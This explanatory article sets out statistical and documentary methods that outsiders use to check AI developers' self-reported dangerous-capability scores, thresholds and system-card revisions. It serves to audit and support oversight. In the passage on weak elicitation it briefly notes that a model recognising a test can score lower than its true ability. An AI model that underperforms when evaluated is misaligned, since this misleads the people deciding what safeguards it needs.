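# Forensic methods for detecting bias in AI developers' self-reported evaluation results

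## What is reported, and how it could be biased

Companies that build large AI models test them for skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer networks. The companies run most of these tests themselves and publish the scores, which help determine whether a model goes on sale and under what safeguards. Forensic methods for detecting bias let outsiders check this published record, usually without the company's help. They examine whether the numbers are arithmetically possible, where they fall relative to the company's own limits, whether the company changed those limits, and whether anyone who repeats a test gets the same result.

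A self-reported result is one that a developer produced and published about its own model. Such results are worth examining because the developer has a conflict of interest, even if no one has behaved badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, points out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and that safety teams can face pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early.

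### From test to published score

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will do, such as add safeguards, when a model reaches certain thresholds. A threshold is a score or a described level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers also publish a system card, or model card, alongside a model to describe its testing and safeguards.

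Most thresholds are described in words rather than defined by a score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that can substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. No test measures this directly, so the developer has to choose tests that bear on it. Every step after that also involves a choice that can affect the score.

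Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the steps. For the lower biological threshold, which concerns significantly helping people with basic technical training make a known weapon, Anthropic chose two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a DNA-design exercise. It then had to choose which model to test. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and also keep a "helpful-only" version without the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Refusals lower scores, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead of the model it was about to sell.

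The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort to bring out what a model can do. Testers who probed Mythos 5.1 by hand generally had web search, research tools and extended reasoning available. A scoring rule, which can be crude, then turns the answers into a number. Anthropic concedes that the automatic grader for the DNA exercise may fail some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus.

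The developer compares the score with a reference value only after these steps. On the long virology tasks, Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the image questions it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On the DNA exercise it met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark requires all 10. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may have crossed the lower threshold. It relied on judgement to decide that the model fell short of the upper threshold, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same decision about the successor model but asked what higher number would have changed it, a question that frameworks without numerical limits leave open.

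### Which way a biased score should lean

A dangerous-capability score measures skills that could help cause severe harm. A developer may gain from a low score, because a high one brings expense and delay. In 2026, OpenAI determined that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them, monitored the model whenever it used tools, and paused any internal workload that did not yet comply. OpenAI also extended the monitoring to customers' use, at what it describes as significant computing cost.

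Customers bear some of the burden of safeguards. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and pass them to a weaker model, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. By August it had cut the blocks on biology by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Crossing a threshold could once have more serious consequences. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI. Under a rule like that, a score just below the threshold can let a company avoid delaying a launch.

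When a general benchmark score helps promote a model, the developer has an incentive to overstate it rather than understate it. The June announcement described Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly every benchmark tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alongside a price cut.

The starting expectation is therefore that bias lowers dangerous-capability scores and raises advertised ones, but developers can also benefit from reporting dangerous capabilities. The June announcement also describes Mythos 5 as having stronger cybersecurity skills than any other model. This is a warning, but it also advertises the model to people who defend networks. Caution can also push a threshold decision upward. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry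 while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. An investigator therefore has to write down the expected direction of bias before looking at the data. Otherwise, any score could be treated as evidence of bias, with a low one counted as concealment and a high one as hype.

The stakes also differ between thresholds. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just over its 0.80 line, but the company had already treated earlier models as past the lower biological threshold and had the matching safeguards running. The score could have had little effect on the company, so reporting it is only weak evidence of candour. Bias is a greater concern where crossing a threshold would still change something.

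### Five routes to a biased result

A score can go wrong in ways that range from too little effort to fraud, and most of them require nobody to deceive anyone.

The mildest form of bias is weak elicitation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that performance varies considerably with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. A team close to a release date may stop at the first prompt that works tolerably, then try much harder on the coding benchmark that will appear in the launch post. Weak elicitation shows up as a reported score that is lower than the model's general ability would predict, or lower than the score in a re-test, meaning a repetition of a reported evaluation by someone other than the developer. A model that recognises the test can produce the same gap, a problem that cheema discusses in *Anthropic should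 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

A developer that has tested several snapshots, or run a test several times, can also report whichever result suits it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, flags one form of this, in which a developer publishes scores only for a model with its safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed the safeguards. A model's name does not always identify the version tested. In August 2026, OpenAI had two releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at once and told them apart by month. Anthropic writes in one place that all its catastrophic-risk evaluations of Mythos 5.1 ran on the final snapshot, but a few pages later that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only one. That is probably a drafting error, and the helpful-only version would tend to score higher,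 which is against the developer's interest. Real selection would show up as scores with no stated version or number of runs and, across many reports, as bunching, where more results fall just on the favourable side of a threshold than a smooth distribution would predict.

Omitting a test entirely hides more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively, and discusses a related worry, "safetywashing", in which a company satisfies formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Readers can notice an omission when a developer stops reporting a test, or when its rivals report a score and it does not. A biased omission would remove an alarming result. Anthropic has announced that it will drop the DNA exercise because it doubts that the results indicate whether the designed DNA would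 work. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on that exercise, so in this case future cards will lose a reassuring result.

A developer can instead leave the score alone and move the threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's framework records revisions to the threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and to the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic says the research threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms, which is believable. A revision would look bad if it came just before the release of a model that would have met the old threshold, and anyone can check the timing using the dates in the changelog.

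Changing a test can affect whether a model crosses a threshold, just as moving the threshold can. When Anthropic updated its image questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. This didn't affect the conclusion, because both models remained well above the expert average of 0.221, but a change of that size could decide a result closer to the threshold. A developer can also discount a test after seeing the score. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, and Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The objection to simulated people would apply equally to a low score, so a reviewer can check whether the company also raised it when scores were low.

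In the most extreme case, someone alters a number. Invented figures can leave arithmetic traces, such as a percentage that no whole number of correct answers could produce. For example, a model can't score 45.5% on 100 right-or-wrong questions with one attempt at each. Honest mistakes can leave the same traces. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, on other grounds, with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

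### Telling bias from chance

All of these traces have to stand out against ordinary luck. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 45% of 100 questions correctly, and that its threshold is 50%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. For a share p of n independent questions it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The threshold lies one standard error above the score. This is a near-crossing, a result close enough to a threshold that measurement error could put it on the other side. Another 100 questions of the same difficulty might well have done so.

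Now suppose an outsider suspects the developer of understating the model's ability, and very extensive re-testing puts the true success rate at 50%. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that a statistical test is meant to refute, is that the developer asked its 100 questions once, with full effort, and published the result. Under that hypothesis, a score of 45 or lower would occur about 18% of the time, so a score of 45 is no basis for an accusation.

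The outsider might decide beforehand to flag only scores of 41 or lower. The false-positive rate, the probability that a test flags an honest report, is then about 4%. But this strict cutoff also leaves the test with low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a bias of a given size when it exists. If weak elicitation had reduced the true rate from 50% to 45%, the test would detect it about 24% of the time. With 1,000 questions and a similar false-positive rate, the power rises to about 93%.

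On the same figures, a developer that gives the test five times, with 100 fresh questions each time, and publishes the lowest score raises the chance of reporting 45 or less from 18% to about 64%, even though every run was honest. Repeating the same 100 questions raises the chance less, because the runs share any luck in the choice of questions. An outsider also needs to decide in advance which direction of bias to test for, because one who would have been equally ready to flag a suspiciously high score, 59 or more, has double the false-positive rate, about 9%. The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of reports checked, so someone who applies the original rule to 20 honest reports on such models has about a 60% chance of flagging at least one.

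Forensic statistics can find patterns that honest reporting would rarely produce, but they cannot show intent. A model whose true rate is 50% would score 38 or lower by chance about 1% of the time. The probability that a developer who reported such a score cheated also depends on how common cheating is and on what else could have lowered the score, so the 1% figure does not imply a 99% chance of cheating. A doctored figure, a poorly written prompt or a misconfigured test could each explain the score. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the test logs or an account from someone who was there.

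## Assembling the scores, thresholds and dates

The methods below all start from one dataset, which an investigator must build mostly by hand from system cards and safety frameworks. Each row holds one score for one model on one test. If a developer publishes scores for two snapshots of a model, or for a single attempt and the best of ten, each score gets its own row. The example below records the first of the two long virology tasks in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

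| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude Mythos 5.1; either the final snapshot or an earlier helpful-only one |
| Test and version | Long-form virology, Task 1; version not stated |
| Number of items | Not stated |
| Runs and attempts | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Model works through a multi-step task as an agent; details in earlier cards |
| Score | 0.81 |
| Standard error | Not stated in text or caption |
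| Threshold | Numerical mark: above 0.80 is "notable". Formal threshold: words only |
| Date of threshold | Not stated; 1 September 2026 at the latest |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic, which developed it with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science |
| Source | Anthropic's system card, 1 September 2026, p. 22 |

Few of these entries are usable numbers, even though Anthropic is more open than most developers. The expert panel for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it the highest grade of nine companies for sharing information.

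An investigator can sometimes work out a missing standard error. If the developer gives a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is roughly the interval's width divided by 3.92. If it gives only a score p, a number n of right-or-wrong questions and a number k of runs over the same questions, the standard error lies between

√(p(1 − p)/(nk)) and √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 45% on 100 questions with five runs, the standard error is between 2.2 and 5 percentage points. It is 2.2 points if every question is equally hard for the model, and 5 points if the model gets the same questions right every time, so that repeats add no information.

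The virology row lacks the inputs for either calculation, but the investigator can still judge how close the result was. The score of 0.81 is 0.01 above the mark. A test of independent right-or-wrong questions would need about 1,500 questions to have a standard error of 0.01 at that score. One long task is unlikely to contain that much independent information, so the investigator should code the result as a near-crossing.

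The fields for attempts and test version matter because either can change a conclusion. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill with one attempt per task, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a similar case involving test version. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the test's maker, later ran both models on a harder format that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden a real gain.

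Dating the threshold takes a separate search for the earliest document that contains the number. For the 0.80 mark, that means going back through Anthropic's older cards. If a number first appears in the same card as the score, an outsider can't tell whether the company chose it before or after seeing the result, so the row should be flagged. Two more columns are worth adding, one for the direction in which bias would help the developer and one for whether crossing the threshold would still have changed anything.

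### Why archived copies matter

Companies revise system cards after publishing them. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day, removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating the findings of an outside tester, Eleos AI Research. Anthropic also corrected its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release. OpenAI removed a comparison plot from its GPT-6 Astra card after six days, before the HealthBench correction described earlier.

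Both companies announced these changes, which counts in their favour. But OpenAI's change log records the revision to the HealthBench values without listing the old ones, so working out the size or direction of the correction requires a copy of the original card.

Old scores can also change when they reappear in a new card. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. An investigator should therefore take each score from the card that accompanied the model's release and enter any later restatement as a new row. The same applies to thresholds in safety frameworks, because developers revise those too.

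An investigator should save each document on the day it appears, deposit a copy in a public web archive, and check the original again every few weeks. Someone outside Anthropic already keeps a plain-text copy of the company's June card, including the change notes. Plain text makes it easy to compare versions line by line, but the investigator still needs the original file because some scores appear only in charts. Scores read off a chart should be marked as approximate.

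### Recording tests that are missing

A table that contains only published scores can't reveal an omission. The investigator should start instead with a grid that pairs every model with every test its developer has reported before, or that rivals report, and then put an entry in every cell. Where there is no score, the entry says what is known:

- The developer ran the test but described the result only in words. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally outperformed an earlier model on three simulated networks, without giving scores.
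- The developer ran the test and withheld the result. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities, but published no results.
- The developer did not run the test and explained why. Anthropic skipped its automated tests of AI research skill for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.
- The developer reported the test for earlier models and no longer mentions it.

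Anthropic's skipped tests would probably have produced high scores, but the company disclosed that its models had surpassed human scores, so the omission hides little. Unexplained omissions deserve more attention, but they are also common for ordinary reasons. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. They found that developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Interviews with developers indicated that these disclosures get low priority unless they help with product adoption or legal compliance. The study did not cover biosecurity, so it doesn't show how often dangerous-capability scores go missing. Its findings suggest that developers leave out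 much even when no safety threshold is at stake, so a single missing score is weak evidence of concealment.

A missing score should never go into the data as a zero. A safer approach is to run each analysis twice, once with the missing scores at their lowest plausible values and once at their highest, and check whether the conclusion holds both times.

### Thresholds that exist only in words

For a verbal threshold, the investigator copies the exact wording and leaves the numerical column empty rather than filling it with a plausible number, such as the average score of human experts. The developer never promised to act at that number, so any near-crossing would be an artefact of the investigator's own choice. If the developer also gives a numerical mark, the investigator records in another column whether passing it obliges the company to act or only prompts a closer look.

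Judging vague wording is subjective, so two people should code each row separately. Reed and colleagues did this for most of the tests they graded, settled disagreements in meetings, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

In 2025 several developers published scores without saying which score would indicate danger. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say what result would show that they could do so. On three of the four biology knowledge tests OpenAI reported for o3, the model matched or beat human experts. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores or saying what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of the Claude 4 models, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant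 or which tests determined its conclusion.

Anthropic's September 2026 card improves on this by giving a numerical mark for every automated biology test, including two that bear on the upper threshold, which concerns new weapons. One of them asks the model to analyse and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic set marks at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and at the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both parts. The other test asks the model to predict which altered virus shells will assemble correctly, and Mythos 5.1 beat the reference software. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, so these results did not settle its decision about the upper threshold. The marks show which scores the company considers notable, but readers still can't tell which scores would have changed that decision.

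One way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic checks for this by looking for a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It reports seeing no such doubling, but it redacted many of the underlying measures from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. Outsiders can therefore record the numerical criterion and Anthropic's conclusion, but they have little data for checking that conclusion.

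OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. How many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute's panel, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, urged Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and gave similar advice to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also found that xAI had published no data on AI research capabilities and had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. By mid-2026, then, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not closed the gap that was visible in 2025.

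### What public databases already hold

Volunteers have already collected many of the advertised scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduced a common file format for evaluation results and a shared repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format can include a model's answers to individual questions. Where contributors supply them, an analyst can calculate a standard error directly instead of bounding it.

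*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines results from this repository with descriptions of the benchmarks. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It does not compare scores with safety thresholds, so an investigator would have to add those columns. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, which leaves roughly 900 pairs that can be cross-checked between sources.

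For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the fields needed for a re-run, and the outsiders' records contained only 16.6%. For most tests, those fields are the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. A setting that a developer published but nobody entered in the database would count as missing.

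None of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration, meaning a dated plan that fixes the test and its interpretation before anyone sees the result. Some developers may have made such plans privately, but without a public link, an outsider can't use them to show that a threshold was set before the result was known.

The finding most likely to mislead concerns disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues identified 181 groups in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. They flagged a group if

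(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the metric's scale) > 0.05,

and 94 groups, or 51.9%, met that condition. The formula discards the sign of the difference. A developer that reports 70% where an outsider finds 62% gets the same value, 0.08, as one that reports 62% where the outsider finds 70%. A group need not include the developer at all. In one example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, and neither of them made the model. Llama 3.2 is also a family of models of several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same one.

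Honest results can also differ by more than 5 points by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50% and two organisations each ask it 100 fresh questions, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. With 1,000 questions each, this happens about 2% of the time, but the flag uses the same threshold in both cases. Errors in matching names also cause false alarms. When Ghosh and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found that their software had identified the model correctly in 98.3% of cases but the benchmark in only 77.4%.

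The project's live dashboard, *Evaluation Cards*, has since grown to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and now shows a 21% divergence rate between parties. Because the rate has changed this much as the collection has grown, it reflects which results people happened to enter more than how often developers misreport. To test for bias, an investigator needs to use only the groups that contain both a developer's score and an outsider's score, match the settings, and subtract one score from the other, keeping the sign.

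### What fuller reporting would let an outsider test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report many of the details missing from the virology row. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with humans or another baseline, and interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or no points on each criterion.

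Several of STREAM's criteria correspond to forensic tests. With the number of items and runs and a measure of uncertainty, an outsider could calculate the standard error and check whether a reported percentage is possible. The exact model version would help to show whether a developer had switched snapshots between tests. Under STREAM, developers would also report which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before running the test. In the standard's example, a developer registers in advance with another organisation that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. If developers did this routinely, investigators could test for bunching around a known threshold that no developer could move unnoticed.

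Developers would also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and would predict how near-future models will perform. An outsider could compare those predictions with the results in the next system card. Predictions that were repeatedly too low would suggest that the developer tends to underestimate its models.

Reed and two colleagues, who also co-wrote STREAM, applied the standard to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every report completely missed the same seven of the 23 criteria tallied, including full details of elicitation and concrete conditions for proving a conclusion wrong. At least one report met each of the other 16 at least partly, so much of the standard is within developers' reach. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

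STREAM's first version does not cover expert probing or trials with human participants, and Anthropic's decision about the upper biological threshold rested heavily on expert probing. Developers may also withhold sensitive details if an independent organisation vouches for them, in which case the public has to trust that organisation. The standard measures how complete a report is, not whether it is true. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with an invented score, but it would also have to invent item counts, runs and confidence intervals that are consistent with one another.

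## Checking whether reported numbers are possible and consistent

An investigator with a table of scores can start by checking the arithmetic, which requires no access to the model. Researchers in psychology and medicine developed most of the useful checks to find errors and fabrication in published papers. *Statistical inconsistency* (2026), an overview of these tools, attributes most impossible numbers to transcription mistakes.

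### Checks developed for research papers

GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, tests whether an average could come from a given number of whole-number answers. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 52 people who rate a story from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.28. 6.28 times 52 is 326.56, but the ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 326 gives a mean of 6.27 and 327 gives 6.29, so no set of 52 ratings has a mean of 6.28. The check requires the number of answers and the number of decimal places in the reported mean. With D decimal places, it stops working at about 10^D answers, because every printed value is then possible.

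Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for the 21 most serious cases and obtained data or an explanation for nine. All nine had reporting errors. In one, a spreadsheet formula covered the wrong cells, and in another, the researchers had dropped participants without updating the sample size.

GRIM's result can depend on how exact halves are rounded. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients that a journal retracted after concerns about its data and p-values. Two of the trial's means, 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40, are impossible if exact halves round up and possible if they round down. Brown and Heathers accept either rounding, so the trial would have passed their version of the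 test. The same commentary describes a false alarm over studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's score as a single rating, but it was an average of two or three, which makes more means possible.

SPRITE reconstructs sets of answers that fit a reported mean, standard deviation, sample size and range. It starts with answers that have the right mean and shifts them until the standard deviation also matches. HackerNoon's *Introducing SPRITE and the case of the carthorse child* applied it to a 2012 study by the food researcher Brian Wansink, whose figures implied that at least one schoolchild had an implausibly large helping of carrots. A later correction described these as matchstick carrots, which are about a quarter the size of baby carrots. A misdescribed unit can therefore cause a false alarm. This study had other problems, including that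 the carrots eaten did not equal the carrots taken minus those left over. The journal eventually retracted it.

The program statcheck recalculates a paper's p-values from the type of test, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) notes that statcheck can read these inputs only in the strict format used by psychology journals. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values and found an inconsistency in about half of the papers. One-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, can cause false alarms. A t statistic of 2.31 with 86 degrees of freedom gives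 p = 0.02 in a two-sided test but p = 0.01 in a one-sided test.

The anaesthetist John Carlisle devised a check for clinical trials, which usually include a table comparing the groups' age, weight and other traits before treatment. If the researchers assigned patients at random, the p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many values near 1 mean that the groups are suspiciously alike. The check needs the mean, standard deviation and group size for several traits. In 2017 Carlisle flagged PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its investigators then found that they had assigned some households and clinics as groups instead of randomising each person. The journal retracted the paper and published a new analysis. Related traits, such as height and weight, can cause false alarms because their p-values are not independent.

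Digit tests look for unnatural patterns in the digits themselves. According to Benford's law, in many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share that start with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Lecture slides from the University of Mannheim apply the law to Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that banks manipulated, and measure the gap between the actual and expected digits with a chi-squared statistic. Honest numbers in a narrow range break the law too. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres start with 1.

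### Which checks suit AI reports

Digit tests mostly don't work on evaluation scores, because the scores lie between 0% and 100% and each report contains few of them. Eight developers' scores on a popular science benchmark, listed in the table below, all start with 4, 6, 7 or 8. If Benford's law applied, there would be only a 0.06% chance that none of the eight started with 1, 2 or 3, so the test would flag these scores simply because the models did well.

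Carlisle's method requires random assignment, so it applies only to the occasional trial in which a developer assigns people to work with or without a model. SPRITE could help with the same trials, but it adds nothing for right-or-wrong questions, because the share of correct answers, p, already determines the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)).

System cards seldom contain the test statistics that statcheck needs, but an investigator can recalculate confidence intervals instead. A score of 45% on 100 independent questions should have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 55%. If the developer reported 43% to 47%, it may have measured only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions and ignored the variation that comes from choosing which questions to ask. The interval would then be misleadingly narrow, even though the score was genuine.

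GRIM carries over best, because a benchmark score is often just the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

### Applying GRIM to a 198-question benchmark

Developers often advertise scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The set has 198 questions, as *The Metanym Game* (2026) records in an audit of its own results. A single pass through them can produce only scores that are multiples of 1/198, which are about 0.505 percentage points apart.

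GPT-5's score was 85.7%, which would be 169.69 correct answers out of 198. A single pass can't produce that score, because 169 correct answers would be 85.4% and 170 would be 85.9%. The table repeats the calculation for eight scores collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that also tests models. Seven of the scores came from the developers, and Mistral's came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.

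| Model | Score (%) | Nearest single-pass scores (%) | Fewest full runs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 85.4, 85.9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 74.7, 75.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.2, 71.7 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 69.7, 70.2 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.4, 87.9 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 86.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7, 71.2 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 48.5, 49.0 | 4 |

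Only Gemini's score fits a single pass, and rounding every score up or every score down would not make the others fit. Most likely, the developers averaged over several runs, which is good practice because it reduces chance error. A developer might also have left out questions that the model gave no usable answer to. For example, 168 correct answers out of 196 is 85.7%. Epoch's table doesn't list the number of runs, but the developers may have stated it elsewhere. The mismatch shows only that these scores are not plain single-pass results, which is not evidence of misconduct.

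Averaging also quickly weakens the check. With r runs, the possible scores are 1/(198r) apart:

| Runs | Gap between possible scores (percentage points) | Share of one-decimal percentages that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 99% |

With six or more runs, every one-decimal percentage is possible. A developer could restore much of the check's power by reporting a second decimal place. *The Metanym Game* reports its scores this way, such as 72.22% for 143 correct answers. At that precision, GRIM can still catch some errors with up to about 50 runs.

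A score can also pass the check without coming from a single run through the questions. One in five percentages reported to one decimal place matches a whole number of correct answers out of 198 by chance, so one match among eight scores is unsurprising. A developer could also ask each question many times and count only the model's most common answer. This tends to raise the score but still gives a whole number of correct answers, so GRIM can't detect it. The check is therefore better at detecting harmless averaging than at detecting a choice that could inflate a score.

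GRIM also works on some dangerous-capability scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes CyBench, a hacking test, as having 40 tasks. Grok 4's score of 0.43 fits 17 successes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the next model 0.39, which a single run of 40 tasks can't produce, since 15 successes would be 0.38 and 16 would be 0.40. Two runs with 31 successes between them would produce it, and so would 15 successes out of 38 if two tasks had failed to run. Dropping tasks that failed to run could bias the score, but averaging two runs would not. xAI calls the figure an "unguided success rate" without giving the number of runs. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) complains that announcements often leave unclear whether a score counts one attempt at each problem or several.

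### Checking whether several scores can hold at once

Some systems get more than one score on the same test. Suppose a developer tests a filter that should block dangerous requests on P dangerous and N harmless ones. The filter correctly blocks TP of the dangerous requests and correctly allows TN of the harmless ones. Then

accuracy = (TP + TN)/(P + N),

recall = TP/P,

precision = TP/(TP + N − TN).

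For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, recall is the share of dangerous requests it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked requests that are dangerous. If the numbers of dangerous and harmless requests in the test set are known, these scores depend on the same two unknown counts, which are how many requests of each kind the filter blocked. Only some combinations of scores are therefore possible. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes how a computer can search for whole-number counts that reproduce every reported score within rounding error. If it finds none, either a score or the assumed set-up must be wrong.

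Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present *mlscorecheck*, free software for this search, and give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. With TP = 81 and TN = 850, accuracy is 0.8464, recall is 0.81 and precision is 0.3506. If a report gave the same recall and precision but an accuracy of 0.8473, the three numbers couldn't all be right, even though each would pass GRIM separately. An accuracy of 0.8473 means 932 correct decisions out of 1,100. Recall of 0.81 fixes TP at 81, so TN would have to be 851, which would make precision 0.3522 instead of 0.3506.

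The method can also test a proposed explanation. Several groups had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from a dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative cases. One paper used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the cases among the parts and found that none could produce the paper's scores. The scores became possible once they assumed 244 positive cases, the number the researchers had after adding artificial cases modelled on the real ones. This supported an earlier finding that researchers had probably included artificial cases in the test data that closely resembled cases used to train the system.

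The same test can also show that an apparent inconsistency has an innocent explanation. When Fazekas and Kovács checked highly cited papers on skin lesions, the scores in one paper looked impossible until they applied the unusual weighting the paper described. In another paper, all 20 sets of scores were inconsistent, and no alternative reading they tried resolved the problem. Errors of some kind are also common in papers on software defects. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) audited 49 such papers, and Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, report that 22 of them contained demonstrable errors.

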